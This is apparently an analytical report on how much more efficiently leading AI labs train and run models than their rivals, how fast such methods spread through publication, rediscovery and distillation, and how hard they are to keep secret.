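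The comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 is the best evidence for a large efficiency gap between leading labs, since both are reasoning models. But Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so the gap may reflect a weakness at xAI more than a secret at OpenAI. The comparison also conflicts with the MIT study, in which xAI had the highest compute factor of the five American labs. This disagreement over which lab was ahead casts doubt on such a large gap.

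None of these comparisons includes the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending and nearly a quarter of MiniMax's. If the two companies had produced equally good models from final runs of equal cost, MiniMax would have needed less than half as much research compute as OpenAI. It might have done so by using better research methods, or by reading what others had already worked out.

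### Newer evidence

Meta's recent history shows how quickly a lab's relative efficiency can change. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and could then match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, the benchmarking service Artificial Analysis judged that Muse Spark had closed Meta's gap to the frontier in a single release, although the model still trailed on tests of long practical tasks.

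Meta measured the improvement by training a series of small models and extrapolating, and nobody outside the company has checked it. The two releases were a year apart, so ordinary software progress would account for a gain of threefold to tenfold. Still, if the claim is roughly right, a company with about a million H100-equivalents had been using methods several times less efficient than those available elsewhere, and then caught up within a year. Large gaps between labs can exist, but this one arose because Meta fell behind, not because a leader pulled away.

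The leading labs have since stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate training compute with any confidence, so outsiders can compare the newest models only roughly. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on its index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. At the Llama rates, if they still apply, a two-point lead corresponds to 1.3 to 1.7 times as much compute. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as many chips as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If their training runs differed in the same proportion, the extra compute alone could explain Astra's lead, and the labs would be about equally efficient. Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, 167 to 164, so which model leads depends on the task.

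### How large private multipliers have probably been

Gaps between individual labs overstate the private multiplier, which compares a leader's efficiency with the average of its rivals, weighted by their compute. Suppose that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was ten times as efficient as Meta and 7.6 times as efficient as xAI, but no more efficient than Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Using the December chip counts, its private multiplier against the four together would have been only 1.5, because DeepMind and Anthropic had 63% of the four labs' chips and would have kept the average high however inefficient the other two were. To reach the 2.5 it needed, OpenAI would also have had to be about 1.8 times as efficient as DeepMind and Anthropic.

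A lead of that size over close rivals is quite possible. It is within the gaps the MIT study found between large models, and comparisons of individual models are too imprecise to rule it out. But most of the evidence suggests smaller differences between the strongest labs. In ordinary times, a range of 1 to 3 seems reasonable for a leader's private multiplier against the other frontier labs, with the lower half more likely. After a breakthrough like reasoning, it may approach 10 for a few months on the tasks that benefit most. These estimates apply to released models, so they would miss a method that a lab used only internally.

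The multiplier should be higher against the whole world, because many chips belong to companies with weaker methods. Under the same assumptions about the four American rivals, OpenAI's private multiplier is 2.3 if everyone else is three times less efficient than OpenAI, and 3.6 if they are ten times less efficient. Both are well short of 8.2. Even if every other developer's chips were useless, DeepMind and Anthropic, if as efficient as OpenAI, would together have had 1.6 times its effective compute. OpenAI could have matched the rest of the world only by being much more efficient than those two.

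## What efficiency in running models adds

The comparisons between developers so far have concerned training. A lab that trains no more efficiently than its rivals could still run its models much more cheaply, and outsiders wouldn't see this in its chip count or its test scores. Once AI systems do the research, the cost of running them determines how many a lab can employ:

AI workers = inference chips × tokens per chip per hour / tokens per worker per hour

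If a lab triples the number of tokens each chip generates, it can run three times as many AI workers or let each one reason three times as long. Alternatively, it can keep the same workforce and move two-thirds of those chips to other work.

The number of agents that a given set of chips can run depends heavily on the model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

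Longer reasoning can also substitute for more training. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, if a model can solve a task given enough inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. More efficient inference can therefore make each worker more capable, but not on tasks the model can't solve however long it reasons.

### When training and inference gains multiply

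A model with N active parameters takes about 6N operations for each token it trains on and 2N for each token it generates, so any discovery that reduces N saves compute on both. Suppose better data lets a model half the size reach the same ability after training on the same amount of text. Training then takes half the compute, and so does generating each token. Each of the lab's chips can do twice as much work as before, whether it trains models or runs them, so the lab is twice as efficient overall. Multiplying the two savings to get 4 would count the same discovery twice.

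Gains multiply when they apply to the same chips. A lab that has already doubled what its training and inference chips can do might then double the number of tokens a chip can generate from any given model. Its inference chips would then do four times as much as they did originally, while its training chips would still do only twice as much.

The same double counting can occur with yearly trends. Under Chinchilla scaling, the best model size grows as the square root of training compute. If a lab triples its training efficiency and uses the gain to match an old model, it can reduce the model's size, and the compute needed to run it, by a factor of about 1.7. Estimates of falling inference costs already include this saving. If the lab instead uses the gain to train a better model of the old size, each copy is more capable but takes as much compute to run as before. A separate inference gain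 then lets the lab run more copies.

Some apparent savings only move compute from inference to training. Developers can train a small model on far more text than Chinchilla scaling recommends, which takes more compute during training but less for every later token. The venture capital firm a16z names this practice as one cause of falling prices.

### Where the savings come from

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, plus a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far. Each second, an H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes and perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations. If each parameter takes one byte and two operations, a chip serving a single request uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Most inference methods reduce the amount of reading or do more computation with each read.

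Batching serves many requests together, so the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. A batch of about 300 requests would keep an H100's arithmetic units busy, but the caches usually fill the memory before the batch gets that large. The vLLM serving system, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2023, wastes less memory by storing the caches in small blocks. It handled two to four times as many requests as earlier systems at the same response speed.

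DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the cache by storing a compressed version of it. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V2 model needed 93.3% less cache than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model and could generate up to 5.76 times as much text on the same hardware. Both figures also include savings from lower numerical precision, and the second also includes gains from V2's sparse design.

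DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, so it does about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary, or dense, model of the same total size. The saving is smaller in practice, because a dense model of equal ability would need fewer than 671 billion parameters. The chips must also hold all the parameters in memory and pass data between experts. In *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), mixture-of-experts models were often the cheapest open models at high scores, while dense models remained cheapest at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

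Lower precision stores each number in fewer bits, so the chip has less data to read from memory. In 2022, Frantar and colleagues used their compression method, GPTQ, to cut a 175-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 3 with little loss of accuracy. The compressed model generated text about 3.25 times as fast on Nvidia's A100 chips. A lab can repeat this kind of saving only a few times, because few bits are left to remove.

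Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, one pass yields on average

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is 3.4 tokens, before subtracting the cost of drafting. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias of Google measured a two- to threefold speed-up in 2022, with no change in the output. The method uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Large batches use the same idle capacity, so a busy lab can't simply multiply the two gains.

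Distillation lets a lab run a smaller model in place of the large one. The savings can be very large, although prices are only a rough measure of them. In Epoch AI's price data, Microsoft's partly distilled Phi-4 matched GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond seven months later. It cost $0.12 per million tokens, against $7.50 for GPT-4o at launch.

All six methods are public, so a lab gets no private multiplier just from using them. Its private gain would have to come from better versions of them, from unpublished methods, or from distilling a strong unreleased model into ones that are cheaper to run.

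### How fast prices have fallen

The labs disclose little about their methods, so prices are the most plentiful evidence on inference, but published estimates of how fast they are falling differ widely. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that reached a fixed score on each of six benchmarks and found that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. For GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year.

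Price per token is misleading when newer models write more tokens for each answer, as reasoning models do. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied prices by the tokens each model used and found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye estimated a 13-fold fall in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). In one of their examples, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

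Two studies of token prices found much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a regression to adjust posted prices across the whole market for capability, and estimated that they fell about 40% a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly factor |
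|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest price per token at a fixed score | About three years to March 2025 | 9–900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed benchmark score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–10 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost of a fixed benchmark score | From 2023 | 13 |
| Zhu | Posted price per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (1.4–2.4 across methods) |
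| Du | Token prices, economy and mid-tier models | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 and 1.6 |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models each study follows. Zhu's index tracks posted prices across the market, where new models usually enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. The other approach follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Estimates also vary with the capability level. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores but only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

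Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but withdrew an earlier result because the data were too weak to show whether that price had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's analysis, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

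None of these rates measures how many more frontier researchers a lab can run each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rising cost per task to longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks where they succeed half the time, and that this percentage hasn't risen.

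### Why prices hide private gains

A price reflects the seller's hardware and profit margin as well as its software. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these. They assumed that profit margins have little effect on the price trend for open-weight models, which any company can host, and then removed a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs from that trend. For GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold yearly fall in price splits into factors of 3.2 for software, 1.4 for hardware and 1.2 for competition. For a set of competition mathematics problems, the 11.7-fold fall splits into 3.3, 1.4 and 2.5. The software factor is about the same in both cases, and competition accounts for most of the difference.

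The software figure of about 3 depends on counting only models that offered the best value when they appeared. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score did not clearly fall after adjusting for hardware (a factor of 0.85, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 1.7). The figure of 3 also includes gains from better training data and distillation, so it overlaps with the estimates of software progress in training.

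Even a perfect measure of the market's software progress wouldn't reveal what one lab knows. Suppose two labs both charge $10 per million tokens, but one spends $6 on serving them and the other spends $2. The second has a threefold cost advantage that buyers can't see. It has little reason to cut its price if customers already want more than it can serve, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Conversely, a lab with ordinary methods can look efficient by selling at a loss.

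### A lab with 100,000 AI researchers

Suppose a lab has 1 million H100-equivalents, divided roughly like those of the leading company in *AI 2027*. It uses 100,000 to run AI researchers (one chip each), 200,000 to generate training data, 200,000 to serve customers, 350,000 to run experiments, and 150,000 to train final models. One chip per researcher may be more than is needed. Milkweed's *Compute as People* roughly estimates that half an hour of H100 time does an hour of expert work, though only on tasks that models can already do.

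The lab then finds a private method that triples the output of every inference chip without changing the model. It has several ways to use the gain:

| Use of the gain | AI researchers | Chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the discovery) | 100,000 | 350,000 |
| Run more researchers | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| Keep 100,000 researchers and move the spare chips to experiments | 100,000 | 417,000 |
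| Also move the chips saved on training data and customers | 100,000 | 683,000 |

With 300,000 researchers, the lab can write code, read results and plan experiments three times as fast. But an experiment that trains a model from scratch still takes as many chips, and each researcher's share of the experiment chips falls from 3.5 to about 1.2. The extra researchers help if they choose better experiments or learn more from each one. In the AI Futures Project's model, tripling the number of researchers would make progress about 1.7 times as fast if each doubling helped equally.

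The lab could run still more AI researchers on its training chips, but that would leave fewer chips for training their successor. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions the common assumption that a lab would train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on the same chips.

For the lab as a whole, the gain is much less than threefold. If a fraction f of its compute goes to inference, and it wants to expand all its work in the same proportion, an inference multiplier of m gives an overall multiplier of

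1 / (f/m + 1 − f)

With f at 0.5 and m at 3, the multiplier is 1.5. Even if inference needed no compute, the multiplier would be only 2, less than the 2.5 that OpenAI needed to match the other four leading American labs at the end of 2025.

The limit is less strict if many of the experiments involve reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at each problem. If half the experiment compute went on generating attempts, f would rise to 0.675 and the threefold gain would multiply the lab's overall computing power by 1.8. To reach 2.5, the lab would still need inference methods nine times as efficient as its rivals'.

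## How quickly efficiency gains have spread

Nobody has published a systematic record of how long AI labs keep their training and inference methods to themselves. The evidence consists of a few case studies, many measurements of how far some models trail the strongest ones, and older research on other industries. The reported lags range from two weeks to almost two years, largely because the sources measure different things.

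### Publication, job moves and gossip

For years, efficiency gains spread mainly through publication. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) traces how other developers acquired models like GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. Most of the technical ideas they needed had been published, though often after a delay. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and that DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher, a similar but stronger model, for about nine. Both companies seem to have wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model.

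Labs now publish much less, but their results also spread in other ways. Buck and Anders (2026) say in *How useful is the information you get*, a Redwood Research post, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling rule before DeepMind published it in 2022. Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, and others share it in conversation. Anthropic's founders, for instance, came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3. Buck often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and lab researchers occasionally volunteer what sound like important trade secrets.

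This kind of talk is common in other industries. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. At ten of them, staff routinely shared proprietary know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct competitors. Some companies trained a competitor's workers for free. But engineers kept back anything they thought vital to their firm, and they helped only people who could return the favour.

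If AI researchers behave similarly, small improvements should spread quickly among the leading labs, while the most valuable methods spread more slowly. A lab with nothing to offer in return would hear less about both kinds. Even a minor secret can last if a firm guards it. One minimill kept a rolling technique secret for several years, earning an extra $140 a ton, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting.

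There is very little evidence on how fast methods spread through theft. Rethink Priorities left espionage and leaks by staff out of its case studies because neither seemed to have mattered by 2022. A successful thief could get a method on the day the lab discovers it, so the lags in past cases may be far longer than the lag for a lab that a capable intelligence service has penetrated.

### Rediscovery

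Rivals can also work out a method for themselves, and they can commit people and chips to it more confidently once someone else has succeeded.

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. But according to Rethink Priorities, they had not realized how useful it would be or how predictably larger models would improve. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have taken about six months to discover one or the other, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18 months.

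The academics who imitated AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model, knew the broad outline of its design but not the details. Epoch AI reports that within seven months they had built RoseTTAFold, which took roughly half as much compute to train but was less accurate, scoring about 80% on a standard measure against 90% for AlphaFold 2.

Reasoning models are the case where gains spread fastest. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months later. Epoch AI also repeats a secondhand claim that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that's true, release dates are a poor guide to which companies know a method, because Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, five months after o1-preview.

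Outsiders relying on publication dates would also have overestimated how long it took to surpass GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model within seven months but didn't announce it until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3's release.

Developers outside the top labs took much longer to match GPT-3. Meta published its replication, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the original by Rethink Priorities' count. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried but had not succeeded by the time of the study. The main obstacle was getting enough compute, followed by finding people who could train models of that size, and secrecy had little to do with the delays. Rethink Priorities thought a core team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more.

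Training a model like GPT-3 became cheaper with time. GPT-3's final training run cost an estimated $12 million, while OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million, partly because Meta's newer Nvidia chips could be up to six times as efficient. Other developers had also released software for training large models. A follower may therefore never need to learn how the leader did something, because the rest of the field gradually supplies what the follower lacks.

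### How other industries compare

Secrets also leaked in older industries, usually more slowly than in the AI cases. In 1985 the economist Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they knew in detail how it worked within about a year. The AI cases may not be typical, though, because a case study of how methods spread can't include a method that a lab has hidden successfully.

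Copying a product takes time and money even when a firm knows how it works. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators took about 70% as long as the original firm to get from the start of applied research to the first sale, and spent about 65% as much. Even among successful patented products, imitators had copied 60% within four years.

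Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitators needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more than all of it. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. In many of these cases, the innovator's patents did not disclose know-how it had gained from long experience with related products. Training a frontier model takes a lot of this kind of know-how, such as how to keep a run stable across tens of thousands of chips, so a rival that learns the idea behind a method in conversation may still need months to make it work.

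### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best measured in AI, because outsiders can test both. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to calculate this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the strongest model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months.

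This is a generous test, because the open model doesn't have to score higher than the older one. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a higher score overall raises the lag to six months. The average difference in scores, 8 points, suggests an even longer lag, since OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

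*How far behind are open models* (2026) uses a different method on 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first crossing a certain score and an open model doing so. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks. It gave them 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

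| Comparison | Lag, months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, open model not significantly worse | 4 |
| Epoch AI's index, open model scores higher | 6 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 4–5 |
| AISI's simulated network attack, best open model | just under 7 |
| Furniture assembly | 7 |

Open models lag about twice as long on the private benchmarks as on the public ones. Their developers probably train on material that resembles the public tests, so the longer lag may be closer to the truth. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions from leaking, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

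It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on one set of machine-learning tasks. *How far behind are open models* found that, across 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI also found a slight increase, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. On hacking tasks, however, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a general range of four to eight months and also reported that the gap had narrowed over two years.

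Timing how long open models took to match closed ones covers only the gaps they have already closed, so it is of little use for estimating how long they will take to match the newest closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would make the same jumps. In August, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the best open-weight model to date was still far behind at turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

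### What distillation saves

Distillation lets a follower match an older frontier model without learning how the leader built it. DeepSeek showed how well this can work when it trained smaller Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on 800,000 examples generated mostly with its own R1 model. The examples totaled only about 4 billion tokens. The table gives scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions.

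| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute distillation had saved. Distilled models needed several times less compute than ordinary models with the same scores on GPQA Diamond, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. The large difference between the two tests suggests that distillation saves much more compute when passing on some narrow skills than when passing on general ability.

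There is less evidence on general ability. Olmo 3, a recent open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. But GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

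Followers can get enough of a model's outputs to train on through ordinary access to it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange was around 10,000 tokens, 10 million would amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models.

But a distilled copy has to be reasonably large. The scores in the table fall steeply for the smallest models, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundredth the size of its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on browser attacks.

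Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning. To build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, a follower probably still has to set up practice environments and do much of the reinforcement learning itself. It can use the outputs of last year's frontier model to copy that model's abilities, but it won't learn from them how to train next year's frontier model.

### What stayed hidden before release

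Lags measured from release dates all start too late, because a lab has a new method before it sells anything made with it. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. By Buck and Anders' count, OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret for 10 months, from November 2023, when a forerunner called Q* already existed, to September 2024.

If OpenAI had the method for 10 months before announcing it, and Anthropic needed two more weeks, the secret lasted 10.5 months. If R1 marks the end of the secret, it lasted about 14 months. Both figures are probably too high as measures of OpenAI's advantage, because an early version of the method in 2023 wouldn't have been worth as much as the finished one. OpenAI may not have known it was ahead, since Buck and Anders heard that it wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method.

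Secrets that last this long may have become rarer. Buck and Anders think competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them, and that fewer secrets as important as o1's remain. Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview, but it still published test results a month after its own staff began using the model.

Buck estimated the whole advantage of working inside a frontier AI company by asking how many months into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be equally useful. Buck guessed 2.5 months, and the company employees who answered the same question gave similar figures.

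This estimate answers a question about information that helps to make AI safe, and Buck considered algorithms the least important part of that information. The question also concerned a well-connected outsider, who hears more than most people, and an employee who knows only one company's secrets. The estimate therefore isn't the average life of an efficiency secret, and an efficiency method could stay private for a year without changing it much. Still, if the labs had many important methods that nobody outside had heard of, their staff would probably have given a longer figure.

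### Why a capability lag doesn't measure the life of a secret

A leader's private multiplier lasts as long as rivals lack its methods. The capability lag, which is the time rivals take to match the leader's results, also depends on their chips and on what they can distil. A lab with few chips may know every method the leader uses and still be far behind, as the developers trying to reproduce GPT-3 were. A lab whose methods are a year out of date may still match the leader's last model by distilling it. Buck and Anders make this last point about open-weight models, whose scores probably understate how far behind their developers' algorithms are.

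The following equation shows how much these factors can matter:

gap in effective compute = gap in training compute × gap in methods / saving from distillation

If software progress is tenfold a year and leading labs' training runs stay the same size, a model four months behind the frontier has 10^(4/12), or about 2.2, times less effective compute. If its developer also used a tenth of the leader's training compute, the gap between their methods depends on how much compute the developer saved through distillation. Kimi K2.5, a leading open model in early 2026, used roughly a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

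| Distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of | Efficiency of leader's methods relative to follower's | Follower's lag in methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no saving) | 0.2 | 8 months ahead |
| 5 | 1.1 | under 1 month |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4 months |
| 20 | 4.3 | 8 months |

The two lags are equal only when distillation exactly makes up for the missing compute. The first row is hard to believe, since it would make the follower's methods almost five times as good as the leader's. If distillation reduced the compute needed about fivefold, near the top of the range Olmo 3 suggests, the follower's methods would be almost as good as the leader's, so the four-month lag would be almost entirely due to chips.

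The answer also depends heavily on the size of the gap in effective compute. Judging by how much extra compute raised the scores of Meta's Llama models, an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index corresponds to a 2.6-fold to 9-fold difference in compute. If the difference is ninefold and distillation gives a fivefold saving, the follower's methods are almost eight months behind. The same measurements of open models are therefore consistent with method lags from almost nothing to most of a year.

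Open-weight developers may also be the wrong group to look at, because a private multiplier weights rivals by their compute. At the end of 2025, Anthropic alone was using more chips than all Chinese companies together owned. If Anthropic really reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method in two weeks, that reduced OpenAI's private multiplier more than the release of R1 did four months later. There are no comparable measurements of how long methods take to spread between the largest closed labs.

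### From a lag to a private multiplier

If a leader's efficiency grows by a factor r each year and its methods reach rivals after L years, the rivals are using the methods it had L years ago, so its private multiplier is r^L. The lag needed to reach a given multiplier m is therefore

L = ln m / ln r

The last two columns of the table apply this to OpenAI's break-even figures for December 2025, which were 2.5 against the other four leading American labs and 8.2 against the rest of the world.

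| Software progress per year | Multiplier after a 4-month lag | Multiplier after a 10-month lag | Lag needed for 2.5 | Lag needed for 8.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 months | 23 months |
| 10-fold | 2.2 | 6.8 | 5 months | 11 months |
| 60-fold | 3.9 | 30 | 3 months | 6 months |

Common estimates of recent software progress are threefold and tenfold. A 60-fold rate is higher than most estimates, but could occur if AI systems made research much faster. At tenfold, OpenAI would have needed to keep its methods private for about five months to match the other four labs, which is within the range of lags seen so far. To match the rest of the world, it would have needed to keep all its methods private for 11 months, about as long as the secret behind o1 lasted if Anthropic reproduced it that quickly.

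These figures assume that the leader produces all progress and that it stays private until it leaks. But academics, suppliers and competitors produce much of it, and some is public immediately. If the leader produces only 30% of the field's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and hides all of its share, the exponent shrinks to 0.3 × L. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a four-month lag then gives a multiplier of only 1.3, and a multiplier of 8.2 requires a lag of about three years.

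The formula also assumes that every method leaks after the same time. When lags differ and progress is steady, L should be the average lag, with each method weighted by the logarithm of its gain. Suppose nine-tenths of a lab's progress leaks after two months and the other tenth stays private for two years. The average lag is 4.2 months, and the tenth that stays private longer contributes 2.4 of them. The typical method's lag can therefore be a poor basis for estimating the multiplier, because most methods may spread within weeks while a few well-kept ones provide most of the lab's advantage. Outsiders are least likely to have heard of those few.

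Large breakthroughs don't fit a steady yearly rate. The private multiplier of about 9 that OpenAI may have had on difficult science questions came from o1's training method alone, and the lag determined only how long the advantage lasted. A lab that makes a discovery of this size needs to keep it private only long enough to use it, which might be three months for a single large training run.

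## Whether efficiency gains can be kept secret, and whether automated research would help

Most of the known lags come from years when AI labs did little to protect their methods. A lab that tried harder might keep its methods private for longer, though its research would probably suffer somewhat. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026), describes what a lab would have to do to protect an algorithmic insight from a given kind of attacker. Algorithmic insights here are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems cheaper or better. The report doesn't say which of them a lab should protect.

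### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A training method is harder to protect than a model's weights. A lab can keep the weights on a few secured servers and forbid copies on laptops, but a training method exists in code, documents, chat messages, slides and researchers' heads. A few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal it.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, how hard an insight is to protect depends on how complex it is, how many staff need it for their work, where the lab records it, and whether outsiders can infer it from a product. For example, anyone could see from OpenAI's o1 that a model could be trained to reason at length, but outsiders may be unable to detect a subtle training trick from the product.

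Valuable insights aren't necessarily harder to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism, the core of the Transformer, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND's coding scheme for the workshop gives a 30-minute call as an example of how someone might pass on an insight. Its appendix lists many well-known insights, all now public, without sorting them by size. Some would clearly fit into such a call and others would not:

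| Fits into one conversation | Does not fit |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla scaling (increase training text along with model size) | A system for cleaning and filtering web text on a large scale |
| Gradient clipping (limit the size of each adjustment during training) | Software that divides a training run's memory among many chips |
| Speculative decoding (let a small model draft and a large one check) | The chip-level code behind FlashAttention |
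| Prompting a model to reason step by step | A working process for training on human preferences, including the data and tools |

The division is a matter of judgement, since a researcher could explain the idea behind FlashAttention in a few minutes and the listener could still need weeks to program it. But the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which accounted for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, were both easy to describe. If recent gains have come mostly from better data, as Beren argues, more of today's secrets may be datasets and long processing pipelines that a departing employee couldn't reproduce from memory. These might stay secret longer than earlier advances, though nobody has tested this.

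A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. This gives little protection to a leader with a modest chip share, because its main rivals have all three.

### How methods get out

RAND's findings rest on expert opinion. Twenty specialists took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by filling in worksheets. RAND also interviewed eight experts. The twenty specialists judged whether attackers of various strengths could carry out each kind of attack and whether defences could stop it. RAND turned these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared them to find where the proposed defences were too weak or too strong.

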